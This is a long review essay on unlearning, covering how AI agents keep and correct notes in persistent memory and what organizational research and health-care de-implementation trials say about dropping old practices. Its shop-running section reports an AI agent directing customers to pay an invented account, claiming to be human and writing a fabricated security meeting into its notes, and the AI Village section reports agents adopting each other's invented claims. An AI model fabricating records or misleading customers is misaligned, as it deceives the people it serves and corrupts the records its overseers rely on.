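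Every hour, the software restored the island and started a new session, so only the agent's files carried over. One file was a log of events, which the agent could add to but was told not to edit. The other contained knowledge and techniques. The agent was told to label entries in this file, for instance as verified or as a hypothesis, and to rewrite any belief it disproved. At the start of each session, the agent's input included the whole knowledge file and one-line summaries of the log.

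The agents climbed, built towers, made pictures out of cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Almost all discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Six found that an object thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which Cloos and colleagues had not known. The files grew steadily, and the agents rarely deleted anything.

Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four tasks, with an hour on a fresh island for each. They gave the same tasks to 13 beginners with empty memory files.

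| Task | Experienced agents | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar to beginners, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | All reached more than 4 blocks |

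Experience helped on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, two experienced agents did worse than every beginner.

### Beliefs that lasted and beliefs that didn't

Agent 7 was among the weakest tower builders, although it knew how to make more cubes. It had written, falsely, that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. A beginner's transcript suggests how this belief could form. Several of the beginner's placements failed before it worked out the right height for each block. An agent that gave up before then might conclude that placing doesn't work.

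Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it only about two centimeters, and added that climbing was "a dead end". It never stood on a raised platform during its 30 hours or in the tests, and it spent most of its time making pictures on the ground. The other 12 agents all recorded that they could get onto platforms by jumping and then moving, and one beginner climbed a plateau within its first hour. Agent 12's belief closely fits the hot stove effect, because the agent had advised itself against the attempts that would have corrected the belief. The "verified" label may have made this worse, since the file's instructions defined it as something to trust.

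Other false beliefs did not last. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that it could not place the rock. In its second hour it tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the Spire. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten rounds. It later tried 50 rounds, which took 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. It realized it had mostly been grabbing the blocks just after letting go of them, and withdrew the claim. Both agents corrected themselves because they tried the activity again, which agent 12 never did.

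In the clearest case of a false causal explanation, an agent concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic, although the simulation has no aerodynamics. The agent had based this conclusion on measurements that were not comparable.

### Erasing one item from memory

To test whether the notes affected performance, Cloos and colleagues took three agents and erased every mention of one item from each agent's two files. They then ran the edited and original versions five times each on all four tasks.

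| Agent | Erased item | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock creates cubes | Built two five-block towers on average instead of six; other scores did not change |
| 7 | Blocks should be thrown, not placed (false) | Built taller towers |
| 1 | Throwing in mid-jump sends an object higher | Took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire, but got more objects onto it in the other task |

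These comparisons are stronger evidence than the notes alone, because an agent may ignore what it has written, as some agents with ReasoningBank seemed to do. The two versions of agent 7 had the same model, island and other notes, so the edited version's taller towers show that the false belief was keeping the towers low. Without that comparison, a weakness at placing blocks might have explained both the note and the low towers. Agent 2's unchanged scores on the other tasks suggest that editing a memory does not damage performance in general.

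Agent 1's result shows that a true note can also do harm. Cloos and colleagues suggest that, without the throwing technique, the agent went back to placing objects, which is slower but more reliable. This resembles a competency trap because a technique that worked well for one task displaced a better one for another. However, the experiment didn't test whether practice was the reason. The result is also less certain than the others because it is one of 12 comparisons with only five runs per version and was not the effect the erasure targeted.

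Cloos and colleagues chose which agents to edit, and the five runs of each version used the same memory, so the experiment cannot show how common such beliefs are. Agent 12's belief about jumping probably kept the agent on the ground, but the evidence is only observational because they did not erase that belief.

### Agents that play Pokémon

Public projects have run for much longer. In Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream run by David Hershey of Anthropic, successive Claude models have played *Pokémon Red*. The agent directly remembers only its recent actions, but as Mills explains in *The blackout strategy*, it regularly summarizes them in files that it can read later.

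Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes how Claude got lost in a cave called Mt. Moon and deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which returned it to a nearby Pokémon Center. Claude wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted all its notes about it, so the mistake removed useful notes rather than adding a false one.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, an account by viewers, describes longer failures. Claude Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to notice them. It spent weeks and over 50,000 reasoning steps in one building because it kept overlooking or dismissing the key card it needed. It eventually picked up the card for no apparent reason. It is unclear whether the agent's notes preserved the belief that such items were worthless or whether the model would have ignored the card anyway. In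 a later building, which took 112,000 steps, it repeatedly wrote incorrect notes about which switches opened which barriers.

One viewer recalled that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct note about what a floor switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It kept good notes on puzzle solutions and reused them, but it could also see the switches better and had new tools for enlarging and saving parts of the screen, so it is unclear how much the notes contributed.

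Comparisons with Google's Gemini have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* a year earlier, but with more elaborate supporting software. The viewers also attribute some of its early progress to having learned in training where to leave a particular city.

*On getting unstuck*, a commentary on these runs, includes Opus 4.7's response to a question about the times Claude got stuck. Its explanation was that earlier versions had written down false beliefs and then acted on them. Parts of the viewers' account support this, but a model's later opinion about other models' behavior is weak evidence.

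### Agents that run shops

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its input. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but the correct lesson did not last, and it was offering them again within days. Anthropic does not report whether the agent had written the lesson down.

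For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. After a night in which it had claimed to be a person, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to its notes, it learned at the meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and then returned to normal. The false record may have helped end the episode, but Anthropic does not know how the agent recovered.

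*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. The agent could also see at all times what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic compares such procedures to "institutional memory". They do not depend on the agent learning the right lesson from a bad sale. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic had also introduced newer models and better tools, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

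Anthropic also gave the agent a manager that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though refunds and credits each gave up all the revenue from a sale. A second agent with the same blind spots may therefore be a poor check on the first one's mistakes.

Forgetting a sound rule was still a problem in 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that managed a shop in San Francisco. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy that it had written and forgotten.

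### Agents that share their mistakes

The AI Village is a public project in which agents running on different models pursue goals together and talk in a group chat. In May 2026, the operators asked them to improve their memories. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), several agents independently arrived at similar systems of files. They also tested a supposed limit of 7,500 characters on their memory and found that it applied only when a memory had to be shortened, not during ordinary updates.

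Shared records can also spread errors. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* warns that when one agent makes something up, others may document it and then base decisions on it. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, the outside blogger floomf2653 interprets one incident as such a case, saying that Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly believed someone had hacked it and GLM-5.2 accepted the claim.

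It can be hard to tell whether an agent in the AI Village corrected an error by itself or had help. The operators try not to intervene, but sometimes do when agents misunderstand their software or stray far from a goal. Between April and August 2025, viewers could also write to the agents and helped them get unstuck.

These projects revealed failures that a benchmark designer might not think to test, such as an agent inventing a meeting in its notes or deleting good notes because of a false belief. The projects do not show how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the accurate notes or the uneventful days. People are also more likely to write about unusual failures, such as a shopkeeping agent that claims to be human, than about notes that save time.

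### Instruction files in software projects

Researchers can study more examples of agent memory in software projects. Many projects include a context file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents read at the start of a session. These files mainly contain developers' instructions rather than lessons an agent has inferred, but they influence later sessions in a similar way.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files for coding agents from 1,925 projects. The files were hard to read and changed through frequent, small additions. About 76% covered how to run tests, 71% covered implementation details and 68% covered the software's architecture. All of these can change as a project develops, so the files need regular maintenance.

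*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents follow their context files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Agents with a context file also ran more tests and read more files, which raised costs. Many context files include an overview of the code, but these overviews did not help agents navigate it.

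Whether the files improve results is less clear. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites one study in which the files saved OpenAI's Codex agents time and computation, and a larger one in which they did not significantly affect whether Claude agents' solutions were correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, classifies the experimental evidence as null or conflicting.

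Because agents follow these instructions so closely, an outdated one could do harm. If a project stopped using uv and nobody updated the file, agents would probably keep using uv. The guide's author found smaller inconsistencies in their own files, including a list of skills with three different totals. In another case, a group of agents relied on an outdated copy of a skill catalog. The author fixed this by having the software check the file's digital fingerprint whenever it reloaded the catalog. This check can detect when a copy no longer matches the original, but it can't detect whether the original's advice has become wrong.

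## Case studies of unlearning in organizations, and the dispute over the concept

A developer can correct an outdated instruction file by deleting a line. A company has more to remove, because its old methods also exist in machines, training courses, job descriptions and the expertise of senior staff. In a book chapter from 1981, the organization theorist Bo Hedberg argued that organizations have to discard old knowledge to make way for new. He called this unlearning and defined it as "discarding obsolete and misleading knowledge", a phrase that Nguyen (2017) quotes in *The journey of organizational unlearning*, an interview with Hedberg's colleague William Starbuck. (In machine learning, the same word usually means removing the influence of certain data from a model's weights, which is a different process.)

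The idea came from case studies by Hedberg, Starbuck and Paul Nystrom in the 1970s of companies close to failure. Sharma and Lenka (2021) summarize the pattern in these cases in *On the shoulders of giants*, a review of this research. Managers first try to wait out the crisis, which uses up much of the company's money. When they can no longer deny the threat, they take desperate steps against the established way of working. The company finds new methods only after this unlearning stage.

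Hedberg thought individuals also need to unlearn, but Starbuck disagreed. Starbuck told Nguyen that people can learn new things on top of what they know, which pushes the old knowledge into the background. He considered unlearning necessary for organizations, and counted acts such as selling equipment, firing staff, ending training programs and destroying manuals as unlearning.

### A calculator company in crisis

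The best-known case is Facit, a Swedish maker of office machines and furniture, which Starbuck (1983) describes in *Organizations as Action Generators*. Its top managers regarded mechanical calculators as the core of the business. In the 1960s they borrowed heavily to build new plants, and Facit made better mechanical calculators at lower cost than any other company. Sales and profits more than doubled between 1962 and 1970.

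A Facit subsidiary had designed electronic calculators, but Facit's top managers declined to produce them. They expected customers to switch to electronics slowly, because Facit's existing customers liked mechanical calculators. The company had no procedure for asking people who were buying electronic ones. Demand for mechanical calculators then collapsed, and Facit lost money for two years. The managers closed typewriter and furniture factories to save the calculator factories.

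Facit was close to bankruptcy when its board sold it to a bigger firm. The new management found that customers wanted at least three times as many typewriters, and at least twice as much furniture, as the factories could produce. Sales staff had been turning orders away. The company recovered in less than a year and added electronic products.

Facit fits the idea of a competency trap better than Polaroid does, because it had practiced one technology for years and gave the alternative little chance. But the case doesn't clearly support Hedberg's claim about order. The subsidiary's engineers had already learned to design electronic calculators while the top managers still believed in mechanical ones, and that belief prevented the company from using what the engineers knew.

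Nystrom and Starbuck turned such cases into advice for managers in a 1984 article, *To avoid organizational crises, unlearn*. They argued that companies get into crises largely because top managers hold on to beliefs learned from past success. They advised managers to listen to dissent, use unexpected events to question current methods, and treat those methods as experiments. A company already in crisis, they said, should replace its top managers.

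Starbuck (1996) gives reasons for this advice in *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies*. People passing messages up a hierarchy tend to exaggerate good news and leave out bad news, although bad news is more likely to lead to change. Senior managers are also likely to have outdated expertise, and they expect to take the blame if current policies prove wrong. He therefore suggests assuming that every warning is at least partly right, then looking for evidence beyond the message.

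### Hotels, joint ventures and product teams

Other researchers looked for unlearning in organizations that were not necessarily failing. For his thesis, *The dynamics of knowledge in international strategic alliances*, Martin de Holan (2000) followed six hotels in Cuba. Five belonged to alliances with foreign partners and one was Cuban-owned. The hotels worked under similar conditions, but their results differed widely after a few years. Young hotels mainly tried to acquire knowledge, while older ones mainly tried to keep it.

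In *Remembrance of Things Past?*, Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004) built a theory of forgetting from case studies of such alliances. A companion article for managers, *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, distinguishes accidental from deliberate forgetting, and recently acquired from established knowledge. Unlearning is the deliberate loss of established knowledge. A company may also deliberately drop a bad habit it has just picked up from a partner. The same distinction would be useful for agents, because a false lesson is easier to remove before other lessons have been built on it. The six hotel cases are good evidence that organizations forget in several ways, but they are too few to establish what makes deliberate forgetting succeed.

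Eric Tsang studied joint ventures between Chinese and foreign companies. He defined unlearning as discarding old routines to make way for new ones, whether or not the old ones were bad. In an acquisition joint venture, the foreign partner buys into an existing business, so the venture starts with that business's staff and routines. The foreign partner's methods had to displace those routines, which makes these ventures a good place to look for unlearning.

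In papers from 2006 and 2007, Akgün and colleagues instead surveyed members of product development teams about changes in their beliefs and routines during a project, and treated these changes as unlearning. Teams that reported more crisis and anxiety also reported more change. But a team's beliefs may change because it has found something better, so this measure can't separate unlearning from ordinary learning.

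More recent fieldwork suggests that people often keep the knowledge they stop using. *Recent findings on organizational unlearning and intentional forgetting research (2019–2022)* (Kluge, 2023) describes a study in which Brooks and colleagues observed and interviewed 44 firefighters and 14 senior managers in the British fire service. Firefighters easily gave up procedures they rarely used. They agreed to give up others only if they trusted the replacement, and the old knowledge survived as memories and amusing stories.

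Powell and Bartels (2026), in *Unlearning for Democratic Organizing*, studied four British worker cooperatives in the organic food trade, all more than 20 years old. New members had to give up habits from conventional workplaces, such as expecting a manager to make decisions. The cooperatives also regularly reviewed their own purpose and sought contact with other cooperatives. Powell and Bartels conclude that unlearning is a continuing process, whereas Hedberg saw it as clearing space once, before learning. Because they chose only cooperatives that had lasted, the study can't show whether these practices helped them survive.

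### Three processes that support one another

Hedberg's account says little about how an organization actually gives up a routine. Fiol and O’Connor (2017) propose an answer in *Unlearning established organizational routines*. They distinguish what people do when they carry out a routine from their shared understanding of it, and divide unlearning into three processes:

1. Something destabilizes the shared understanding, so that people begin to doubt the routine.
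2. People stop using the old routine and experiment with another.
3. They let go of the old understanding and develop a new one.

Suppose an accounts department requires two signatures on every invoice. An audit finds that the second signature has caught no errors in a year, so the staff begin to doubt it. For a month they drop it and check a random sample of invoices instead. If sampling works well, they come to see it as the proper safeguard.

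The processes also reinforce one another. Each week without the second signature gives the staff more reason to doubt that they need it, and this doubt helps them continue the experiment. The doubt might fade if they went back to two signatures after one bad invoice, so a single announcement that the rule has ended may achieve little.

In Fiol and O'Connor's model, people start using a new method before they have fully let go of the old understanding. This matches the case of the firefighters, who wanted to trust the replacement first, better than a strict sequence of discarding and then learning does. The model is based on psychology and cognitive science, so it still needs a test in organizations. A researcher could record each week what staff do and what they believe while they switch methods.

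### Does anything have to be deleted first?

In *Forget unlearning?*, Howells and Scholderer (2016) criticize Hedberg's claim, which they take to be that people can deliberately discard knowledge before learning and that doing so helps them learn. Hedberg presented this as a finding from psychology, but Howells and Scholderer reviewed the psychological research again and found no support for it.

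This research concerned extinction, in which an animal that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing when the food stops coming. The response can come back after a rest or in a different place, so at least some of what the animal learned must still be there, even though extinction looks like the removal of old knowledge. Extinction also requires experience of the lever without food, and the animal stops pressing because it learns something new about the lever.

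Howells and Scholderer then examined some of the most cited studies claiming to have observed unlearning in organizations. They found no evidence of a separate deletion step in any of them. Typically, people had met what they took to be new facts, adopted a new understanding and, as a result, set the old one aside, which is an ordinary change of theory. Terms such as "learning", "extinction" and "discard of practice" would be enough to describe the other cases. If Howells and Scholderer are right, a manager who tries to make people unlearn an old method before teaching them a new one is wasting time, and would do better to show them convincing evidence for the new method.

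In his interview with Nguyen, Starbuck answers that organizations store knowledge differently from people, but he does not defend Hedberg's psychology. A company can sell a machine or destroy a manual, and a new top manager can't take over until the old one leaves. This is a good reply for physical objects and jobs, but Howells and Scholderer already allow for it when they speak of discarding a practice. It also doesn't show that an organization must discard old beliefs or methods before adopting new ones, since the two can exist side by side, as they did at Facit.

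Tsang (2017) replies more sharply in *How the concept of organizational unlearning contributes to studies of learning organizations*. He makes three main points:

- **Howells and Scholderer seriously misrepresented one of his publications.** This would weaken their account of his work, but it would not supply evidence that deletion helps later learning.
- **Research on organizational learning has many of the same faults.** This may be true, but it is a reason to doubt both fields.
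- **Acquisition joint ventures clearly show unlearning.** They do if unlearning means dropping old routines. Howells and Scholderer could accept every observation and still call it discarding a practice.

To answer the critique, Tsang would need to show that discarding an old routine has an effect of its own. Researchers could compare ventures that ended the old routine before teaching its replacement with ventures that taught the replacement while the old one was still running. If the first group learned faster, Hedberg's sequence would have some support. Tsang's position is fairly modest, and in a second comment, *Stop eulogizing, complicating or straitjacketing the concept of organizational unlearning, please*, he criticizes other supporters for making too much of the idea.

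The closest thing to a direct test came later, from experiments on individuals that Kluge summarizes. Niessen and Lang (2021) taught the rules of an air traffic control task to 66 people in one experiment and 105 in another. Before the rules changed, they told some participants to forget the old rules, some to remember them and some simply to learn the new ones. Those told to forget applied the new rules best. This suggests that deliberately trying to drop old knowledge can help, which Howells and Scholderer had found no evidence for. But these participants may have stopped consulting the old rules while still remembering them, so the result doesn't show that they deleted the old rules from memory.

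The most defensible definition of unlearning is therefore deliberately ceasing to use established knowledge or routines, whether or not anyone forgets them. For an agent, forgetting a lesson and ceasing to use it can be separated. A developer can erase a stored lesson, as Cloos and colleagues did with the false belief about placing blocks, or leave it in memory and tell the agent to ignore it. New text also doesn't push old text into the background the way Starbuck describes for people. When an old and a new value appeared together, Mishra and Mishra's agents sometimes used the old one.

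### How much evidence there is

*Unlearning and forgetting in organizations* (Klammer and Gueldenberg, 2019) reviewed 63 works and concluded that the field needed robust evidence and clearer concepts. *Organizational unlearning as a process* (Klammer, Grisold and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers still disagreed about the concept's foundations and even about whether it was needed.

The number of studies had grown in the meantime. Kluge found 31 empirical studies from 2019 to 2022, 13 on individuals, three on teams and 15 on organizations. Almost all the team and organization studies used interviews or surveys taken at one point in time. In one survey of 255 members of product teams at 80 firms, teams that reported more unlearning also reported handling information better and having more successful products. The link is hard to interpret, because people on a successful project may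 remember themselves as more open to change.

Researchers also tend to study unlearning after a company has changed, when the outcome is known. Discarding knowledge can then look wise simply because the company survived. But Kluge includes a case in which some clusters of specialized manufacturers in Britain and Italy had successfully given up old knowledge, then could not recover it when trade restrictions with Russia made it useful again in 2014. An agent's developer can avoid this loss by archiving a discarded lesson where the agent won't retrieve it.

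### What prompts organizations to give up old methods

Four things may lead an organization to abandon a method: new leadership, trial of a replacement, outside evidence and crisis. All four have accompanied change in the case studies, but no field study has shown that any of them caused it, so they are listed here by how well the timing and details of the cases fit each explanation.

Of the ways to make an organization unlearn, new leadership has the most support. At Facit, the old managers kept their strategy through two years of losses, and the new ones changed it within a year. Starbuck told Nguyen that some other companies changed nothing until outside investors took over. But new owners may also bring money, contacts and a prior decision to change course, and the studies don't compare these companies with similar ones that kept their managers. Replacing leaders can also lose useful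 lessons. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) warns that when senior managers move between jobs, they can leave their mistakes behind without anyone learning from them. Giving an AI agent a newer model but the same memory would be like hiring a new manager who must still follow the old manual.

Trying out a replacement comes second. Starbuck's 1996 article retells the story of gunnery in the US Navy. In 1899, gunners on five ships fired at a hulk for five minutes and hit it twice. The American officer William Sims learned better aiming techniques from Percy Scott, a British officer, and tried them on his own ship. Naval offices in Washington ignored his reports, then produced calculations to prove that the techniques could not work. After two years, Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who put him in charge of target practice. By 1905, a single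 gunner could hit a small target 15 times in a minute.

The trial convinced Sims but not the officials who had only read about it, and the navy as a whole changed only after Roosevelt gave him authority. The case therefore also supports new leadership as a way to unlearn. A simulation by Martignoni and Keil (2021), which Kluge describes, gives another reason to try things again. Simulated organizations gained in the short term from giving up beliefs about what works, but gained more in the long term from giving up beliefs about what doesn't. This fits the hot stove effect, in which false beliefs about what doesn't work go untested.

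There is weaker support for the idea that outside evidence leads organizations to unlearn, because they often rejected it. From the mid-1970s, the Swedish navy repeatedly hunted for Soviet submarines, but the only one it captured had run aground by accident. In 1987, a seal expert suggested that young seals at play had set off one search, but the navy kept dropping depth charges for another ten days. In 1992, new underwater microphones showed that minks could sound like submarines. The defense chief announced this in 1995, after a change of government and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Starbuck believes that both events made it easier to admit the error. Even then, the military maintained that five intrusions since 1981 had been real.

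Organizations seem more likely to abandon old methods under outside pressure that they can't ignore. The manufacturers in Britain and Italy did so when European pollution rules required it, but did not adapt their technology to global competition. An organization can drop a practice to comply with such rules without anyone there being persuaded that it was wrong.

Crisis has the weakest support, although the idea of unlearning began with companies in crisis. Researchers chose many of the companies because they were in crisis, so crisis can't explain why some changed and others didn't. Facit's managers responded to their crisis by protecting the product that had caused it. In *Organizational learning and unlearning*, Starbuck (2017) calls the unlearning stage demoralizing and harmful, and he told Nguyen that some companies did not survive it because it destroyed too many of their resources.

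A disaster can still lead people to test their beliefs. After the first fatal boiler explosion on an American steamboat in 1816, another 230 steamboats had explosions over the next thirty years. Some people blamed demons, and others thought that hot water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. A particularly deadly accident in 1830 led the government to pay for experiments that disproved some of the theories.

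Smaller disruptions may be enough. Starbuck cites a study by Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) of how factories adapted new production processes. About 60% of the adaptation happened in the first two and a half months, and another 23% came in a second burst that began about eleven months after the start. New equipment, new staff or new production requirements set off the later bursts by interrupting the routine, which gave people a reason to reconsider problems they had come to accept.

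## Trials of ways to stop an old practice

New equipment and new staff may disrupt a routine partly because they remove what used to trigger it. Kluge and Gronau (2018), in *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations*, built a theory of organizational change on this idea. They argue that people who give up a routine keep it in memory but stop recalling it, and may recall it again when something reminds them. They therefore advise managers who want to end a routine to remove the reminders, which psychologists call retrieval cues. Researchers have tested this advice in a simulated factory. Health researchers have tested other ways of ending a practice in hundreds of randomized trials, which are the strongest evidence available.

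### Reminders that call up a routine

Kluge and Gronau start from a theory in which each memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how thoroughly a person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now. A childhood phone number can be well learned but hard to recall. Memories linked to the same cue compete, so each time a worker recalls the new routine, that routine becomes easier to recall and the old one harder.

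The cues include sights and sounds, times and places, and parts of the routine itself. Kluge and Gronau divide this last group into information, team, task and object cues. Suppose warehouse packers used to check each box against a printed slip, which a colleague then signed, and are now supposed to scan the items instead.

| Kind of cue | What calls up the old routine | What the warehouse could do |
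|---|---|---|
| Information | The quality manual requires a signed slip | Rewrite the manual to require a scan |
| Team | A colleague stands waiting to sign | Give the colleague another job |
| Task | Each new order prints a slip | Send orders to the scanner |
| Object | Clipboards lie on the packing table | Replace them with scanners |

If the warehouse does all this but keeps its target for boxes per hour, the packers can meet the target only by going back to slips, because they are slower with the scanner at first. Kluge and Gronau cite a 1999 experiment in which time pressure made people return to old routines, and they advise removing such pressure during a change. They also recommend rewarding the new routine, punishing the old one and, where feasible, making the old one impossible, for instance by deleting the old software.

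Kluge and Gronau's extreme example is a company that closes a plant and makes an updated version of the product at a new site with a different mix of workers. This would remove nearly every cue for the old practice at once, but it would also change so much else that nobody could tell whether removing the cues caused the result. Kluge and Gronau accept that their propositions need extensive experimental testing.

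### Replacing a routine in a simulated factory

The same research group ran some of these tests. Schüffler, Thim and colleagues (2019), in *Willentliches Vergessen* ("Intentional Forgetting"), had 57 people, mostly students, learn to make a medical product in teams of three, with each person at a separate workstation. After practicing on three pieces, each team made as many as it could in 40 minutes. Participants practiced again with an app one and two weeks later. On the 21st day they returned, expecting to repeat the routine. The experimenters told them that a company merger had changed it, gave them a new manual and one practice piece, and had them work for another 40 minutes.

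Some steps had stayed the same, some had changed and some were new. Schüffler and colleagues reasoned that each step is a cue for the next, so a changed step should signal that the following step may have changed too. They counted how often people performed a changed step the old way, and counted other errors separately.

| Step | Step before it | Performed the old way | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
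| Changed | Unchanged | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| Changed | Changed | 8.6% | 49.6% |
| Changed | New | 4.0% | 46.4% |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Not applicable | 26.0% |
| Unchanged | Changed | Not applicable | 51.0% |

(A chart in the paper gives 8.8% instead of 18.8% for the first row.)

The results supported part of the prediction. People made about twice as many errors on an unchanged step when the step before it had changed. They also left out a new step 49% of the time after an unchanged step and 16% of the time after a changed one. Contrary to the central prediction, a changed step did not help people perform the next changed step. They also made more errors of other kinds after a changed step.

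The column for old steps is the most informative because it shows that people seldom went back to the old routine, even though they had learned it in the same room and on the same machines. Most of their errors were mistakes in carrying out an unfamiliar process, which removing reminders of the old one would not prevent. Schüffler and colleagues also compared different steps within one routine, and some steps may have been harder than others. They say in their abstract that the experiment proves the benefit of cues, which is too strong a claim.

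They nevertheless advise a company that has changed its name to take the old logo off the roof and throw away the old stationery rather than keep it as scrap paper. An employee who keeps typing an old user name could leave a card with the new logo on the keyboard, since moving it aside adds a new step just before the login. They advise against reminders that merely announce a change, because these bring both versions to mind and force the person to choose.

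*Facilitating and hindering factors for routine adaptations in manufacturing* (Kluge, Schüffler and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies. Each trained 148 people on a routine for two workers, then had them perform a changed version a week later. The first study varied retrieval cues, the second time pressure and the third convenience. Every group worked more slowly after the change, while error rates in the first two studies stayed about the same. Kluge and colleagues concluded that changing a routine takes time regardless of these conditions. They had based the experiments on the theory that such conditions matter, and they called the results unexpected.

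How well people remembered recently learned material did matter. Haase, Matthiessen and colleagues, in *Retentivity beats prior knowledge*, found the same in a similar experiment with 41 people. Those with better memories were better at both learning the first routine and switching to the second. If switching mainly meant getting rid of old knowledge, a good memory might have been a handicap. The result makes more sense if people were mostly learning something new, as critics of the idea that unlearning is a separate process would expect.

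*Intentionales Vergessen und Änderungen in Arbeitsprozessen*, a 2023 research poster from another project, similarly reports that cues did not specifically help people relearn the changed parts of a process in office and computer work. The cues may have made people faster over the process as a whole, especially when several rules changed at once.

The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that removing cues reduces errors. But they may be a weak test of old habits, because participants had practiced for a few hours over one to three weeks, while a warehouse packer may have signed slips for ten years. If people rarely fall back on the old routine, removing cues can prevent very few errors.

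### Why an old habit can return

The extinction research that Howells and Scholderer reviewed gives a better reason to think that cues matter. An animal that has stopped pressing a lever in one cage often starts again when it goes back to the cage where it learned to press, which psychologists call renewal. Pressing can also return after the animal gets some food without pressing.

Similarly, packers who practice with scanners in a training room may go back to slips at their own tables. Temporary staff who know the old method, a printer brought out of storage or a busy December could each bring the slips back months after the change seemed complete.

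Extinction depends on meeting the old cue without the old reward, so removing the cue prevents it. Packers who never see a slip again can't learn a new response to it, and they may sign one out of habit if it reappears. If the old cues are likely to come back, a manager might do better to leave some in place during training and have people practice the new response to them. In Kluge and Gronau's theory, it is better to remove the cues from the start. An experimenter could compare the two approaches by bringing the cues back after six months, which is a much harder test than measuring performance in the first 40 minutes.

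### Randomized trials in health care

De-implementation is the planned reduction or ending of an established practice. In health care the target is usually low-value care, which brings patients little or no benefit given its costs, its risks and the alternatives. A typical example is prescribing an antibiotic for a viral infection. *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?* (Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 10% to 30% of care is low-value, and up to 89% for some practices.

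Researchers have tried several ways of getting doctors to stop:

- Education presents the evidence against the practice, in a lecture or a visit to the clinic.
- Feedback tells doctors how often they use it, often in comparison with colleagues.
- A decision prompt appears on the screen when a doctor is about to order it.
- A changed order form removes it from a standard list or puts something else in its place.

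*Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research*, a review of studies published up to May 2021, found 227 trials. Of these, 72% aimed to reduce the use of drugs, 85% targeted physicians and 51% tested educational sessions. Two-thirds combined several methods. If a clinic gets a lecture, monthly feedback and a new order form, and its prescribing then falls, the trial shows that the package worked but not which part was responsible.

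Publishing lists of questionable medical practices is not enough to make doctors use them less, according to Heus and colleagues. They say active methods of spreading the evidence are more likely to work than passive ones, such as putting a guideline on a website. A 2015 review could not establish which active method was best.

*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* covers 140 randomized trials, about twice as many as a 2023 review found in primary care. It combines their results as odds ratios, but the same odds ratio can correspond to very different numbers of patients. If a clinic reduces unnecessary antibiotics from 40% of patients to 32%, the odds ratio is about 0.7 and eight patients in a hundred are spared. For a practice that only 5% of patients receive, the same ratio means a fall to 3.6%, which spares fewer than two in a hundred. A manager therefore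 cannot judge from an odds ratio alone whether a program is worth its cost.

The combined effects could be overstated for two reasons. Some trials measured an amount rather than a yes-or-no outcome, and the reviewers warn that converting these results to odds ratios may have inflated them. Another 43 trials (31%) reported too little data to include. If trials with disappointing results were more likely to omit data, the remaining trials would overstate the effects.

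### Unlearning and substitution

Helfrich and colleagues (2018) divided these methods into unlearning and substitution, according to the kind of thinking they act on. *Sustainable deimplementation of continuous pulse oximetry monitoring in children hospitalized with bronchiolitis*, the plan for a trial based on their model, describes both. Unlearning appeals to slow, analytical thinking by presenting clinicians with evidence, guidelines and feedback that give them reasons to stop. Substitution works with fast, intuitive thinking by building an alternative into the normal course of work, for instance as a recommended sequence of steps in the electronic records system.

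The trial concerns infants with a common lung infection, whose blood oxygen hospitals often monitor continuously through a skin sensor even when this brings no benefit. A hospital could encourage unlearning by showing staff how many stable patients they had left on the monitor. It could encourage substitution by having the records system suggest occasional checks instead once a child no longer needs extra oxygen. A tired doctor could follow that suggestion without remembering the evidence.

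Helfrich's model implies that people can be persuaded to stop a practice and still continue it. *Addressing low-value pharmacological prescribing in primary prevention of CVD*, which concerns unnecessary drugs for preventing heart disease, notes that doctors can find it hard to suppress a familiar way of thinking even when they know it no longer works. They may also feel that they are losing control and become defensive.

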